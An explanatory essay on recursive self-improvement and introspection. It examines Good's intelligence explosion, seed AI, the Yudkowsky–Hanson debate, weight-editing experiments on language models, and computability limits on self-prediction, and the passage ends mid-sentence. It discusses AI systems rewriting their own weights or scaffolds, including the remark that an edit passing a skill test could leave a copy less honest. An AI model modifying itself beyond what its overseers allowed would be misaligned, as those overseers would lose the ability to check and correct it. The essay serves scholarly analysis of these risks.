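# Self-modification through introspective understanding: could a mind that can inspect its own mechanisms improve itself quickly?

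## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Self-modification through introspective understanding is the idea that a mind with exact knowledge of its own reasoning and motives could redesign itself quickly and under its own control. People have only partial knowledge of this kind and can do little with it. A person who sees exactly why she procrastinates still cannot directly change the cause. A computer program is better placed because the machine that runs it can also copy, display and change it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a series of ever faster improvements that would end far above human ability. In the introspective version, there is a further reason to expect speed, because the mind would be redesigning itself and could see how it works.

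Much of the current writing on recursive self-improvement (self-modification that also makes a system better at making its next improvement) has little to do with introspection. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. An AI company could therefore automate all of its research without testing the claim about introspection.

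### Five steps

The claim is a chain of five smaller ones:

1. The mind has access to its own workings.
2. It understands them well enough to predict what a change would do.
3. It can find a change that helps.
4. It can check the change before relying on it.
5. The gains compound quickly, because each improvement makes the next one easier to get.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a formal version that is close to this list. It conjectures that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can build a model of its own computation, run that model on hypothetical inputs, compare the predictions with what actually happens, and modify itself to shrink the difference. None of these conditions concerns speed, and the paper adds that meeting them does not guarantee steady gains.

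Each step needs the ones before it, so a single failure stops the argument. A mind may have access to its mechanisms but not understand them. It may understand a flaw but not know how to fix it, as doctors can know the cause of a disease and still have no treatment. An unchecked change may do harm, and the harm is hard to catch when the altered mind is the one that has to notice it. A mind that gets through the first four steps may still find one good change, then a smaller one, then nothing. If we give each of the five steps an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole claim has a $0.8^5$ chance of being true, or about one in three.

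A failure blocks only this particular route. If the second step failed completely, the system could still get better by search and selection, which means trying many changes and keeping those that score better, without needing to know why they work. Biological evolution works this way. But the claim would then have to drop the words "under its own control", because nobody, including the system, could tell what else the winning change did.

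### Introspection and self-inspection

"Access" in the first step could mean either introspection or a kind of observation that other people could also make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that can't be used to learn about anyone else's. A man who discovers that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. The same is true of a patient who studies a readout of her own brain activity.

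Introspection is reporting on oneself by a route that an outside observer lacks. A shopper explaining why she chose a pair of stockings seems to have such a route, but whether she really does is a question for experiment. In a well-known study, shoppers denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them, although it had. Self-inspection is reading one's own code or internal numbers with tools, as an outside observer also could. A program that opens and reads its own source file is inspecting itself in this sense, because a programmer with a copy of the file can read the same lines.

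Philosophers use the term privileged access for the advantage the shopper seems to have over people who can only watch her. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as the everyday example, because people know they are hungry without first observing their own behavior. A self-report, which is anything a person or model says about its own states, does not prove such an advantage. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) had Google's Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing.

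Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer reading, and he correctly reports a fever. His temperature helped cause his report, but he did not introspect. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

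The stricter definition is more useful for self-modification because it takes into account the effort needed for access. A mind that introspects in this sense easily gets information that an outside engineer would have to work for, which could be one source of speed. A mind that merely inspects itself starts from the same material as the engineer and can do better only by being more skilled, working faster or working in greater numbers. Experiments can easily blur this difference. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model can request the numbers that arise inside it while it processes a text. This is self-inspection, because a researcher could request the same numbers.

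### Code, weights, activations and scaffold

Programmers write source code to tell a computer what to do. Anyone who reads the language can change a line that means "if the balance is below zero, refuse the payment" and foresee the effect. A language model has source code too, but that code mostly sets the order in which the computer multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. The model's abilities depend on the numbers themselves, called weights. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small adjustments, each making the model's predictions of text a little better, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. Activations are the temporary numbers the model produces while it processes one input, so they differ between a question about chess and a question about soup, even though the weights are the same.

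A model usually runs inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that supplies prompts, tools and memory. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, describes a typical scaffold that builds a prompt, gets a candidate answer from the model, runs the answer against tests, and then either returns it or tries again. "The system improved itself" can therefore mean several things. Zhang and colleagues list four layers that existing systems change: the prompt, the stored memory and skills, the weights, and the scaffold's code. A model that rewrites its scaffold is editing text that a programmer could also read and judge, which is rarely true of weights, even though every value can be inspected.

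A tiny network shows why. Its single unit takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight of 1, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds 1.5. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it would compute "or". A reader can work out what these numbers do even though they are unlabelled. A large network has billions of weights in dozens of layers, and each unit takes its inputs from thousands of others. The same weight may take part in many unrelated tasks, and a single task may draw on weights scattered across the whole network. The computation is also nonlinear, so the effect of changing one number depends on the values of the rest, and nobody can study the weights one at a time and add up the findings. Training rewarded only good predictions, not a layout that anyone could follow.

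Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024) points out that a network's weights and architecture together determine what it does on every possible input, but working out what they mean remains hard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research that tries to reverse-engineer networks, contrasts them with older rule-based programs, which could display the rule they had just run.

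A network also has no natural advantage in reading itself. The computer uses the weights to run the network but does not give them to the network as input. An experimenter can supply them, but there are far too many for the network to take in at once. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) let a small language model edit its own weights and showed it, for each block it picked, some summary statistics and at most 64 of the actual values. A model with more access may still fail to improve itself. Fan and colleagues gave four sizes of one model the same tools and the same view of their own weights, and only the largest made a change that helped.

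The opacity is partial and shrinking. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from raw weights, repaired a network of 171,664 weights that had been driving a simulated car into a ramp. That network is tiny compared with GPT-6 Astra, so full visibility is evidence only for the first step.

### Better, and better at getting better

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

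$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\, \Phi_k).$$

Here $X_k$ is the thing that changes in round $k$, for instance a set of weights, and $\Phi_k$ is the feedback, such as a list of graded answers. $I_k$ is the improver, which proposes changes, evaluates them, selects among them and applies them. In ordinary self-improvement, $X$ gets better each round while $I$ stays the same. Recursive self-improvement requires $I$ to get better as well. For example, a robot that practises grasping cups and drops fewer each week has improved recursively only if it has also revised the way it learns, so that the next skill takes less practice. Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed improver can keep producing better systems for a long time, and that those gains are not evidence of a greater ability to improve.

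A changed improver may not be a better one, so we need a measure. Sunehag proposes measuring the work an improvement takes. There is a recursive gain when a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Suppose the first improvement of a given size takes 100 hours of computing. If no amount of computing produces a second, the gain was a one-off. If each later improvement also takes 100 hours, progress is steady. If the improvements take 100, 50, 25 hours and so on, the total never passes 200 hours however many follow, which is the pattern an intelligence explosion needs. If they take 100, 200, 400 hours and so on, the system still improves itself, but progress slows down.

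A year of quick advances doesn't show that an improver is getting better at making improvements. Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, provided that the people and machines doing the work increase faster than the amount of work required.

### Three comparisons

When a system edits itself and its score goes up, luck is often a plausible explanation. A model that solves 12% of 64 practice questions can gain or lose two or three correct answers just by answering again, so anyone who tries enough useless edits will find some that seem to help. A held-out test, which uses problems that played no part in making or choosing the edit, can show that the gain is real, but not that the system's understanding of itself produced it.

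To test whether a system's understanding of itself improves its edits, an experimenter can replace its proposals with random ones and keep everything else the same. Ling and colleagues did this with a sampler that chose edits at random, under the same selection rules and with the same number of valid tries per round. If the model's edits do no better than the random ones, whatever it grasped about its weights added nothing, and this is roughly what they found on grade-school arithmetic problems. A better result for the model is harder to interpret. It shows that the proposals were better than chance, but the advantage may come from an accident of the set-up. When Ling and colleagues listed the model's components layer by layer, most of its edits went to the first layer on the list, and they did not run the random sampler with that list. To show convincingly that understanding helped, an experiment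 needs a random baseline with the same interface and preferably a prediction, made before the edit, of what the edit will do.

Another comparison is with an outsider that has the same information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an introspection study in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it, then compared their accuracy. To test self-modification, an experimenter would give an equally skilled model the same weights, graded answers and tools, and see whether its edits help as much. If they do, understanding may well explain the improvement, but being the edited system contributed nothing. The choice of outsider matters because a weak one would make the insider's advantage look larger than it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that some apparent successes at introspection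 fail when the rival is any process that needs similar compute, instead of one particular model.

Neither of these bears on compounding. To test for compounding, the experimenter keeps the editor fixed while the edited system changes. Ling and colleagues ran a version of this test in which the original model proposed all the edits and only the copy that answered the questions received them. If self-improvement is recursive, an editor that receives its own edits should pull ahead of the frozen one, and the gap should widen over the rounds. On average, they saw no clear benefit. A fair test needs many rounds, because a slight improvement in the editor will hardly show in two or three. It also needs an editor that changes. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, the editor's weights stay fixed throughout a session and every new session starts from the original model, so even a large gain in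 accuracy there is not evidence for or against the fifth step.

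## The argument that self-understanding brings fast improvement, and the objections

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few lines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

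The argument does not require the machine to understand its own workings. An engineer can design a better engine without understanding her own brain, and an ultraintelligent machine might build a successor that has almost nothing in common with itself. Good did believe, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), that people would have to learn more about the human brain, human thought or both before they could design the first such machine. But he also expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of the brain would explain only part of its behaviour. The explosion he predicted could therefore start from a machine that its builders only partly understood.

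### Chalmers and Sotala on what a designer needs

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument with explicit premises. He argued that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, followed within decades by AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and within decades of that by AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

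Chalmers relies on an extendible method to get from human-level AI to something better. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because improving the act of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into software is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is not a more intelligent one. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. The last two matter here because a researcher can improve a learning algorithm, run it for longer and get a better system without understanding what the system has learned.

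For the later steps Chalmers gives a small proof. Let $G(x)$ be how much of some ability a system $x$ has, and let $G'(x)$ be the most of that ability that $x$ can build into another system. Chalmers assumes that we can build a system with more of the ability than we have, and that from then on $G'$ rises at least in proportion to $G$. If the first machine has $\delta$ times our level, and every machine builds the best successor it can, then after $n$ generations

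$$G(\mathrm{AI}_n) \geq \delta^n\, G(\mathrm{AI}_0),$$

where $\mathrm{AI}_0$ is us. If $\delta$ is 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, the ability passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation. Chalmers says the assumption about proportion is the crucial one, and that diminishing returns could break it.

$G$ could be general intelligence, but programming ability would also work. The proof doesn't mention self-knowledge, because $G'$ measures only what a system can build. Chalmers expects the later steps to go quickly because the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains, not because they would understand themselves. Understanding could still help with what he calls "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising but distant design and going straight to it instead of reaching it through small changes. A designer could learn about possible designs by studying itself,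 but also by studying other systems.

Kaj Sotala's survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives self-modification a larger role. It sorts the advantages of digital minds, including uploads (human brains copied into software), into faster hardware, self-improvement, better cooperation and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Self-improvement covers better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to the mind's own motives. Seeing its own algorithms would help a mind make all of these changes, but an outside programmer could make them too, so self-understanding is helpful but not required in Sotala's account. Other advantages, such as the ease of copying software, don't depend on it.

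### Seed AI

In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: seed AI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a seed AI, a term he had coined, as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. When his correspondent asked what "understand" meant for a program, Yudkowsky referred him to a design document. Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991) dramatizes the same idea. In it, a medical treatment makes a man so intelligent that he perceives how his own mind works and redesigns it.

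Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explains why people can't inspect and modify their own mental mechanisms. A woman can remember a birthday party, but she can't observe her brain storing the memory. She also can't observe how her brain divides her attention or strengthens a skill as she practises, so she can't deliberately change either process. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the lower levels of the brain are much older than deliberate thought, and evolution has not had time to adapt them to it.

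Evolution also can't make two changes that help together but do harm separately, whereas human designers routinely make such coordinated changes. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Some of the words are redundant, so a spare one could stand for a new amino acid. But reassigning it would ruin proteins all over the organism unless a vast number of other changes happened at the same time.

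This is the paper's best reason to expect understanding to beat trial and error. With 1,000 possible edits, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Trying combinations blindly soon becomes impractical, but a designer who knows which parts depend on one another can go directly to the few that make sense.

The 2002 paper also answers the question about "understand", by dividing it into four stages:

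1. The AI can rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does when it makes a program run faster.
2. It grasps what a piece of code is for, so it can see that two differently written routines do the same job.
3. It can connect a simple measure of its own performance, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, with the algorithm responsible. It can then invent new algorithms and test them.
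4. It can trace a continuous line from what intelligence is, through its own thinking as it experiences it, down to its source code.

Yudkowsky adds at the third and fourth stages that being able to invent an algorithm does not mean it will be an improvement.

The fourth stage combines introspection with self-inspection. A seed AI would have an inside view of its thoughts and could also read its own code, so it could match a hesitation in its thinking to the lines of code that caused it. A programmer can read the AI's code but lacks the inside view, and humans can't read their own neurons even if they have an inside view of their thoughts. The inside view would give the AI an advantage over a programmer with a debugger only if it contained something that a detailed log of the program's activity did not, and Yudkowsky doesn't argue that it would.

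Self-understanding is a premise of the seed AI argument because the AI's ability to improve itself depends on it, but it is not the only source of speed. The paper lists better support for introspection as one of ten advantages over human minds, along with faster step-by-step processing and the ability to add hardware. Yudkowsky was also cautious about timing. He expected human programmers to do nearly all of the work in the early stages, and he called recursive self-improvement a consequence of building a seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI."

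The seed AI writings also include the other half of the claim, that the mind would stay in control of its changes, which is absent from Good's lines and Chalmers's proof. On his website, Yudkowsky describes a long-term research programme to work out how a mind could modify itself "deterministically and precisely", including the part that does the modifying.

### Rewriting the algorithm one thinks with

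In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted that at some point one AI would leap far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. He noted that most critics objected to the speed. Hanson instead objected to the idea that the leap would happen inside a single project rather than across the economy.

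In Yudkowsky's central example, someone asks a capable AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI treats this as an ordinary programming problem. But it stores its own memories with the old algorithm, so it installs the new one in itself and works on its next problem with a better memory.

The example requires less self-understanding than the 2002 definition. The AI has to know that it uses the old algorithm and be able to replace it, but the design problem would be the same if the algorithm belonged to another program. A reader asked how the AI could tell that the new version was better. Yudkowsky answered that it would have beliefs about what its memory was for and which of its other abilities relied on it. He thought that without that insight, the AI would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably drive most of the improvement. The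 premises of the 2008 version are therefore design skill and write access, and self-understanding is an aid that lets the AI manage without its programmers.

To explain the compounding, Yudkowsky used a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total interest paid grows in a straight line, $y = mt$. If she reinvests it, the growth depends on what she has already accumulated:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = e^{mt}.$$

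He warned that nobody could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations like this, but he concluded that such a process would probably either stop early or explode, with little in between.

In both of his examples of stopping early, access to its own code was not enough to keep a program improving. An optimising compiler, which has full access to its code, can make itself perhaps 50% faster, but only once, because it then has nothing left to optimise. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb, including some of the rules for making rules. These revisions led to a few more, and then it stalled.

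In one scenario from the debate, improvement compounds without self-understanding. Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who are themselves software running on the chips they design. Suppose chip speed doubles after every 18 months of work as the engineers experience it. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second takes nine, and the third takes four and a half. The engineers know no more about their own minds than human engineers do. Yudkowsky did not think the scenario was realistic, but used it to illustrate a strong feedback loop, which in this case works entirely through speed.

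Understanding might reduce the effort each improvement takes. Michael Vassar, a participant in the debate, had observed that chess players seem to rise through the rankings in proportion to their hours of study, while a search program needs exponentially more computing for the same rise. Yudkowsky found this natural, because the chess computer Deep Blue searched through raw sequences of moves, while the world champion Garry Kasparov searched through the regularities of the game. A mind that knew the regularities of mind design might improve itself as Kasparov improved at chess. But Kasparov understood chess and had no special knowledge of how his brain found its moves. The example is good evidence that understanding a problem helps, but it is relevant to introspection only if studying one's own mind is an especially good way to learn how to design minds.

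### Too complex to understand itself

An old objection holds that any mind clever enough to study itself will have workings too complex for it to grasp. A 2006 mailing-list exchange, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, contains a version about a mind whose top layer oversees the rest. In one kind of program, the lower modules bid against each other, and the top layer is an auctioneer that picks the highest bid and knows nothing about how the modules work. One participant thought there could be no very smart top layer, for much the same reason that the economist Friedrich Hayek thought nobody could run a whole economy from the centre. The reply concedes that a separate top layer can't be as smart as the entire AI, unless the other layers do no thinking.

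The concession still allows a mind to apply all of its intelligence to one part of itself at a time. Yudkowsky gave this answer in 2002. He wrote that a weak AI would have trouble understanding any complex system, including itself. He proposed that it start with small parts, using a clear measure from the programmers of how well each part works, and take on larger parts as its ability grew. Engineers routinely work this way, and no single person understands every component of an airliner. Size alone does not stop a program from inspecting itself, since it can read its own files a little at a time.

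How well this reply works depends on how neatly the mind divides into parts. Telephone switches accept replacement components while running because their designers planned for it. If every part of a mind affects every other, a change that looks good in isolation may do damage elsewhere, and the AI has to understand the whole. A motive such as caution may also have no part of its own but arise from how memory, planning and prediction work together, so an AI that understood each of these separately might still not know why it was cautious. The reply is convincing for a faster memory, but much less so for exact knowledge of one's own reasoning and motives, which the original claim requires.

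### Learned content and opaque networks

Hanson had a different doubt, about whether there is a compact design to improve. He took it from Lenat, who had concluded from EURISKO that researchers overrate architecture and that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat then built Cyc, an enormous collection of everyday facts and rules that people wrote by hand. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. If ability consists mostly of a large body of content, a mind that reads its own architecture will find little there to improve, and the rapid rise through better architecture that Yudkowsky predicted becomes less likely.

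Yudkowsky replied that knowledge does nothing without the algorithms that use it. Researchers had typed large numbers of facts into programs without producing intelligence. He also argued that modest changes to the underlying machinery can have enormous effects, since the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet people can do science and chimpanzees can't.

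Large language models support part of each position. They get their abilities by learning from huge amounts of text, which fits the view that content matters. But the text is useless without a learning algorithm, and no one writes the knowledge in by hand. Since the abilities end up in the weights, a model could understand all the code that trained it and still learn very little about what it can do. It might find a better learning algorithm, but a new model would then have to learn the content again, which takes time and computing power however well the designer understood the code.

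The opacity of weights is a particular problem for the seed AI argument, because its proponents took readable code for granted. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) made it an early milestone for the parts of a seed AI to produce a single "choreographed" thought, meaning one whose every step the builders had worked out in advance. Somebody would therefore understand the initial workings of such an AI, whereas nobody plans those of a trained network. Supporters recognized this difficulty. LessWrong's *Recursive self-improvement*, an entry in the wiki of a forum where many of these ideas developed, concedes that neural networks would find it harder to improve themselves than an architecture built for the purpose. LessWrong's *Seed AI* makes much the same point about both neural networks and evolutionary algorithms.

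One reply is to build AI whose code stays readable. This would protect the argument, but only for machines that don't exist, since today's most capable systems are neural networks. Another is to develop better tools for reading weights. A network could use such tools to inspect itself and gain real self-knowledge, but its developers could use them too, so it would have no privileged access. A third reply, based on Chalmers's extendible methods, is to improve the learning process without reading the weights. This is a good defence of continued improvement, but it doesn't involve self-understanding.

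### Centuries of improvement without access

People have long improved their thinking without inspecting their own neurons. They invented writing, which extends memory, and later algebra, controlled experiments and computers, each of which made further discoveries easier. Critics conclude that a mind can improve its thinking without access to its mechanisms, and that human history is a reasonable guide to how fast self-improvement goes.

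Yudkowsky accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second. He says human brains have stayed nearly the same throughout recorded history while the knowledge they work with has grown. As he put it, "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." In 2002 he had used the term "weak self-improvement" for progress made by a fixed intelligence, and "strong self-improvement" for progress that also raises that intelligence. He argued that if culture sped up so much while brains stayed the same, nobody should expect progress to follow the same curve once brains improve too.

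Hanson answered that whether something looks new depends on how one describes it. He said that earlier kinds of growth had also made further kinds possible, and that the issue was how similar those cases were to an AI changing its own architecture. Critics can also question the focus on the fixed brain. A physicist with a notebook, a computer and a library can solve problems that she couldn't solve alone, so perhaps the thinker that matters is the person together with her tools, a combination that has changed enormously since the Stone Age.

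Yudkowsky is right that the two processes differ, but we can't infer from this how much faster the second would be. No mind in recorded history has rewritten its own basic algorithms and become steadily better at doing it, so we can't tell from history whether such a mind would improve at the human pace or much faster. We do know from history that knowledge can build on itself at an increasing rate among thinkers who have almost no access to their own mechanisms. This weakens any argument that acceleration requires such access. Today's AI agents can improve in a similar way, by keeping better notes or writing themselves new tools, while their weights stay the same.

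### Experimenting on copies

Supporters answer several of these objections at once by arguing that a digital mind doesn't have to understand itself, because it can experiment on copies of itself. It can change something in a copy, test it on a set of problems and compare the results. If the copy does worse, the original can delete it and lose only some computing time. People can't do anything comparable with their own brains. Chalmers suggests that people might raise the intelligence of emulated brains by modifying them, and Yudkowsky thought somebody would certainly try this with uploads, which would then modify themselves.

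The ability to test many copies at once is a serious argument for fast improvement, with or without self-understanding. If one of a thousand possible edits helps and nobody can tell which, a thousand copies, each with a different edit, could find it in a single round of testing. A mind whose insight had narrowed the list to ten would need only ten copies, and so a hundredth of the computing, but it would still need one round. If computers are plentiful and the tests are short, insight hardly changes how soon the improvement arrives.

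The reply removes introspection from the argument and leaves only search and selection. The mind is treating its copy as a laboratory animal, and an outside engineer with the same copy and the same computers could run the same experiment. The mind's advantage over humans comes from being software, which is easy to duplicate, alter and restore.

Self-understanding could still help a mind choose which experiments to run. It would matter most where tests take a lot of time or compute, or where several changes help only in combination, since even a very large number of copies can't try every set of three or four edits. A modified copy might also report that its reasoning now felt clearer or that it had stopped caring about something. Such reports would be valuable if they were accurate. Control over side effects is harder to get from testing, since a test of mathematical skill will not reveal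 that the winning edit also made the copy less honest.

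## What computability theory allows a program to know about itself

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can work out with unlimited time and memory. It shows that the first step of the claim, access, is possible, because any program can have a complete copy of its own text. It also limits the second step, understanding, because no method can predict every program's behaviour from its text.

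### How a program can contain itself

It looks impossible for a program to contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would need another copy inside it, and so on without end. The solution is to use one piece of text twice. Anyone who follows this English instruction will write out the instruction itself:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

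A program that prints its own source code is a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in the programming language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The quoted text is a template for the whole line, with a gap (`%r`) where the template itself goes. The command at the end fills the gap with the template in quotation marks and prints the result, which matches the original line character for character. This avoids an infinite regress because the template contains a gap instead of a copy of itself.

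In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can do much more with their own text than print it. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, restates Kleene's second recursion theorem for programmers. Write $[\![p]\!](x)$ for the output of program $p$ on input $x$. For every program $p$ that takes two inputs, there is a program $p^*$ that takes one, such that for every input $d$

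$$[\![p^*]\!](d) = [\![p]\!](p^*, d).$$

A programmer can therefore write $p$ to take the finished program's source code as an extra input, and the theorem turns $p$ into a program $p^*$ that doesn't need that input. In one of Jones's examples, $p$ outputs 1 if its two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, so $p^*$ outputs 1 if its input is its own source code and 0 otherwise. Other choices of $p$ give programs that search their own source code for a slow loop, or simulate running that code.

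The proof uses a specialiser, which is a program $s$ that takes a two-input program and a value, and returns the same program with the value already filled in as its first input. Let $q$ be the program that, on inputs $x$ and $d$, runs $p$ on $s(x,x)$ and $d$. Then $p^*$ is $s(q,q)$, and

$$[\![p^*]\!](d) = [\![q]\!](q,d) = [\![p]\!](s(q,q),\,d) = [\![p]\!](p^*,d).$$

Like the quine, $p^*$ stores a shorter text, $q$, and rebuilds the whole from it.

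Jones notes that a program in a suitable language can rebuild its own text in a fixed amount of time. Using that text can take far longer. Amtoft and colleagues wrote a program that computed $n!$ (the product of the numbers from 1 to $n$) by interpreting its own text. It ran interpreters inside interpreters, $n$ levels deep, and took exponential time. When they added a symbol to the language that stands for the text of the running program, the computation took linear time.

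Most real programs get their own text more simply, by opening a file, but the theorem shows that they could do without the file. Both methods are self-inspection. The theorem also applies to a language model together with the code that runs it, because the code and weights are a finite string of symbols, like any other program.

Self-knowledge is harder for a mind that begins without a description of itself. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, points out that no general method exists for inferring a system's rules from its behaviour, and that a physical system generally disturbs itself when it measures itself. In classical physics this disturbance can be made as small as one likes, but quantum mechanics sets a minimum. A computer can copy its stored code without damaging it, so programs largely escape both problems. People face both because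 a human brain holds no written description of its own wiring.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wondered whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce, and over many generations some of their descendants have become more complex. But the example of factories seemed to rule this out for machines, because a machine tool needs a full plan of the product and the equipment to carry it out, which makes the tool more complicated than the parts it makes.

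Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts. It has a builder $A$, a copier $B$ and a controller $C$. The builder can construct any machine from a tape describing it, and the copier can duplicate any tape. The machine carries a tape describing $A+B+C$. The controller runs the copier to duplicate this tape, runs the builder to make a new $A+B+C$ from one copy, and attaches the other to the new machine. The new machine can then reproduce in the same way.

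Like a quine, the machine uses one text in two ways. Its builder follows the tape as instructions, and its copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. Yanofsky (2003), in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, derives a self-reproducing machine from the recursion theorem in a few lines.

Von Neumann then added extra equipment, $D$, to the machine and a description of it to the tape. If a random accident changes the description of $D$, the offspring has altered equipment and passes the alteration on. An accident in the description of $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually leaves the offspring sterile. He concluded that machines below some minimum complexity, which he guessed at millions of parts, can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. The machine copies accidental changes to its tape faithfully,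 without ever predicting what they will do.

### What the text doesn't reveal

In 1951 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as whether it ever outputs "yes". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "yes", which anyone can check by searching the text.

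The recursion theorem gives a short proof that no checker can always correctly report whether a given program ever outputs "yes". Suppose such a checker existed. We could then write a program that obtains its own text and runs the checker on it. If the checker reports that the program sometimes outputs "yes", the program always outputs "no". Otherwise, it always outputs "yes". Either way, the checker is wrong, so it cannot exist. The same construction that gives a program full access to its own text therefore rules out any general method of determining behaviour from text.

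Rice's theorem rules out only a method that always answers and is always right. A checker may still be right about almost every program people write, or return "don't know" for the difficult ones.

### Predicting one's own output

A similar argument applies to a program with a predictor of its own. Let PREDICT be any program that takes a program's text and forecasts whether its output will be "yes" or "no". The program SPITE, from *Computational Theory of Biological Function I*, contains PREDICT and does the following:

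1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs PREDICT on that text.
3. It outputs "no" if the forecast is "yes", and "yes" if the forecast is "no".

SPITE falsifies whatever PREDICT forecasts. If PREDICT never finishes, it makes no forecast, and SPITE never outputs anything. A better predictor doesn't help, because we can build a new SPITE around it.

The forecast fails because it changes the behaviour it predicts. An observer can predict SPITE correctly with a method that SPITE does not contain, such as running a copy and waiting, because that forecast does not affect what SPITE does. The outsider can therefore correctly predict what the program's own predictor can't, which is the reverse of privileged access. Lloyd (2013) gives an everyday example in *A Turing test for free will*. He used to study the menu at length in a favourite restaurant, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife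 knew exactly what he would order.

These arguments allow programs to run forever, which real ones don't. Lloyd therefore considers deciders with a deadline, and counts a missing answer at the deadline as "no". Every decision is then predictable in principle, because anyone can run the decider until the deadline, but the prediction may take too long. If PREDICT needs $t$ steps to forecast SPITE's answer, SPITE needs $t + C$, where $C$ is the small number of steps it takes to fetch its text and reverse the forecast. If SPITE can finish before the deadline, the forecast is wrong. If PREDICT is so slow that SPITE misses the deadline, SPITE's answer counts as "no", and PREDICT may forecast "no" correctly, but too late. A general predictor that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself.

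The prediction is always possible with enough extra time. Lloyd cites a result by Hartmanis and Stearns showing that time proportional to the square of the limit is enough. For a limit of a million steps, that is on the order of a trillion steps. He concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself."

This result means that a mind may have to run a changed version of itself to find out how that version would behave. But the theorem is about the worst case, and shortcuts are common. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes about a thousand steps, but a reader who knows the formula $n(n+1)/2$ can predict the answer, 500,500, almost at once.

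Predicting how often something will happen is also easier than predicting each case. If PREDICT forecasts "yes" at random with probability $p$, SPITE outputs "yes" with probability $1-p$, and these probabilities are equal when $p$ is one half. *Computational Theory of Biological Function I* proves more generally that some randomised predictor always matches SPITE's output statistically, although any single forecast may be wrong. Similarly, a mind could know its error rate without knowing where its next error will be.

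### A program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to build a program that tries to improve itself. It has three parts. The simulator $f_T$ runs a given program for at most $T$ steps and records what happens. The evaluator $V$ grades the record, and the modifier $M$ takes the grade and the program's text and writes a new text. By Kleene's theorem there is a program $\omega$ that applies all three to itself, so that for any input $d$

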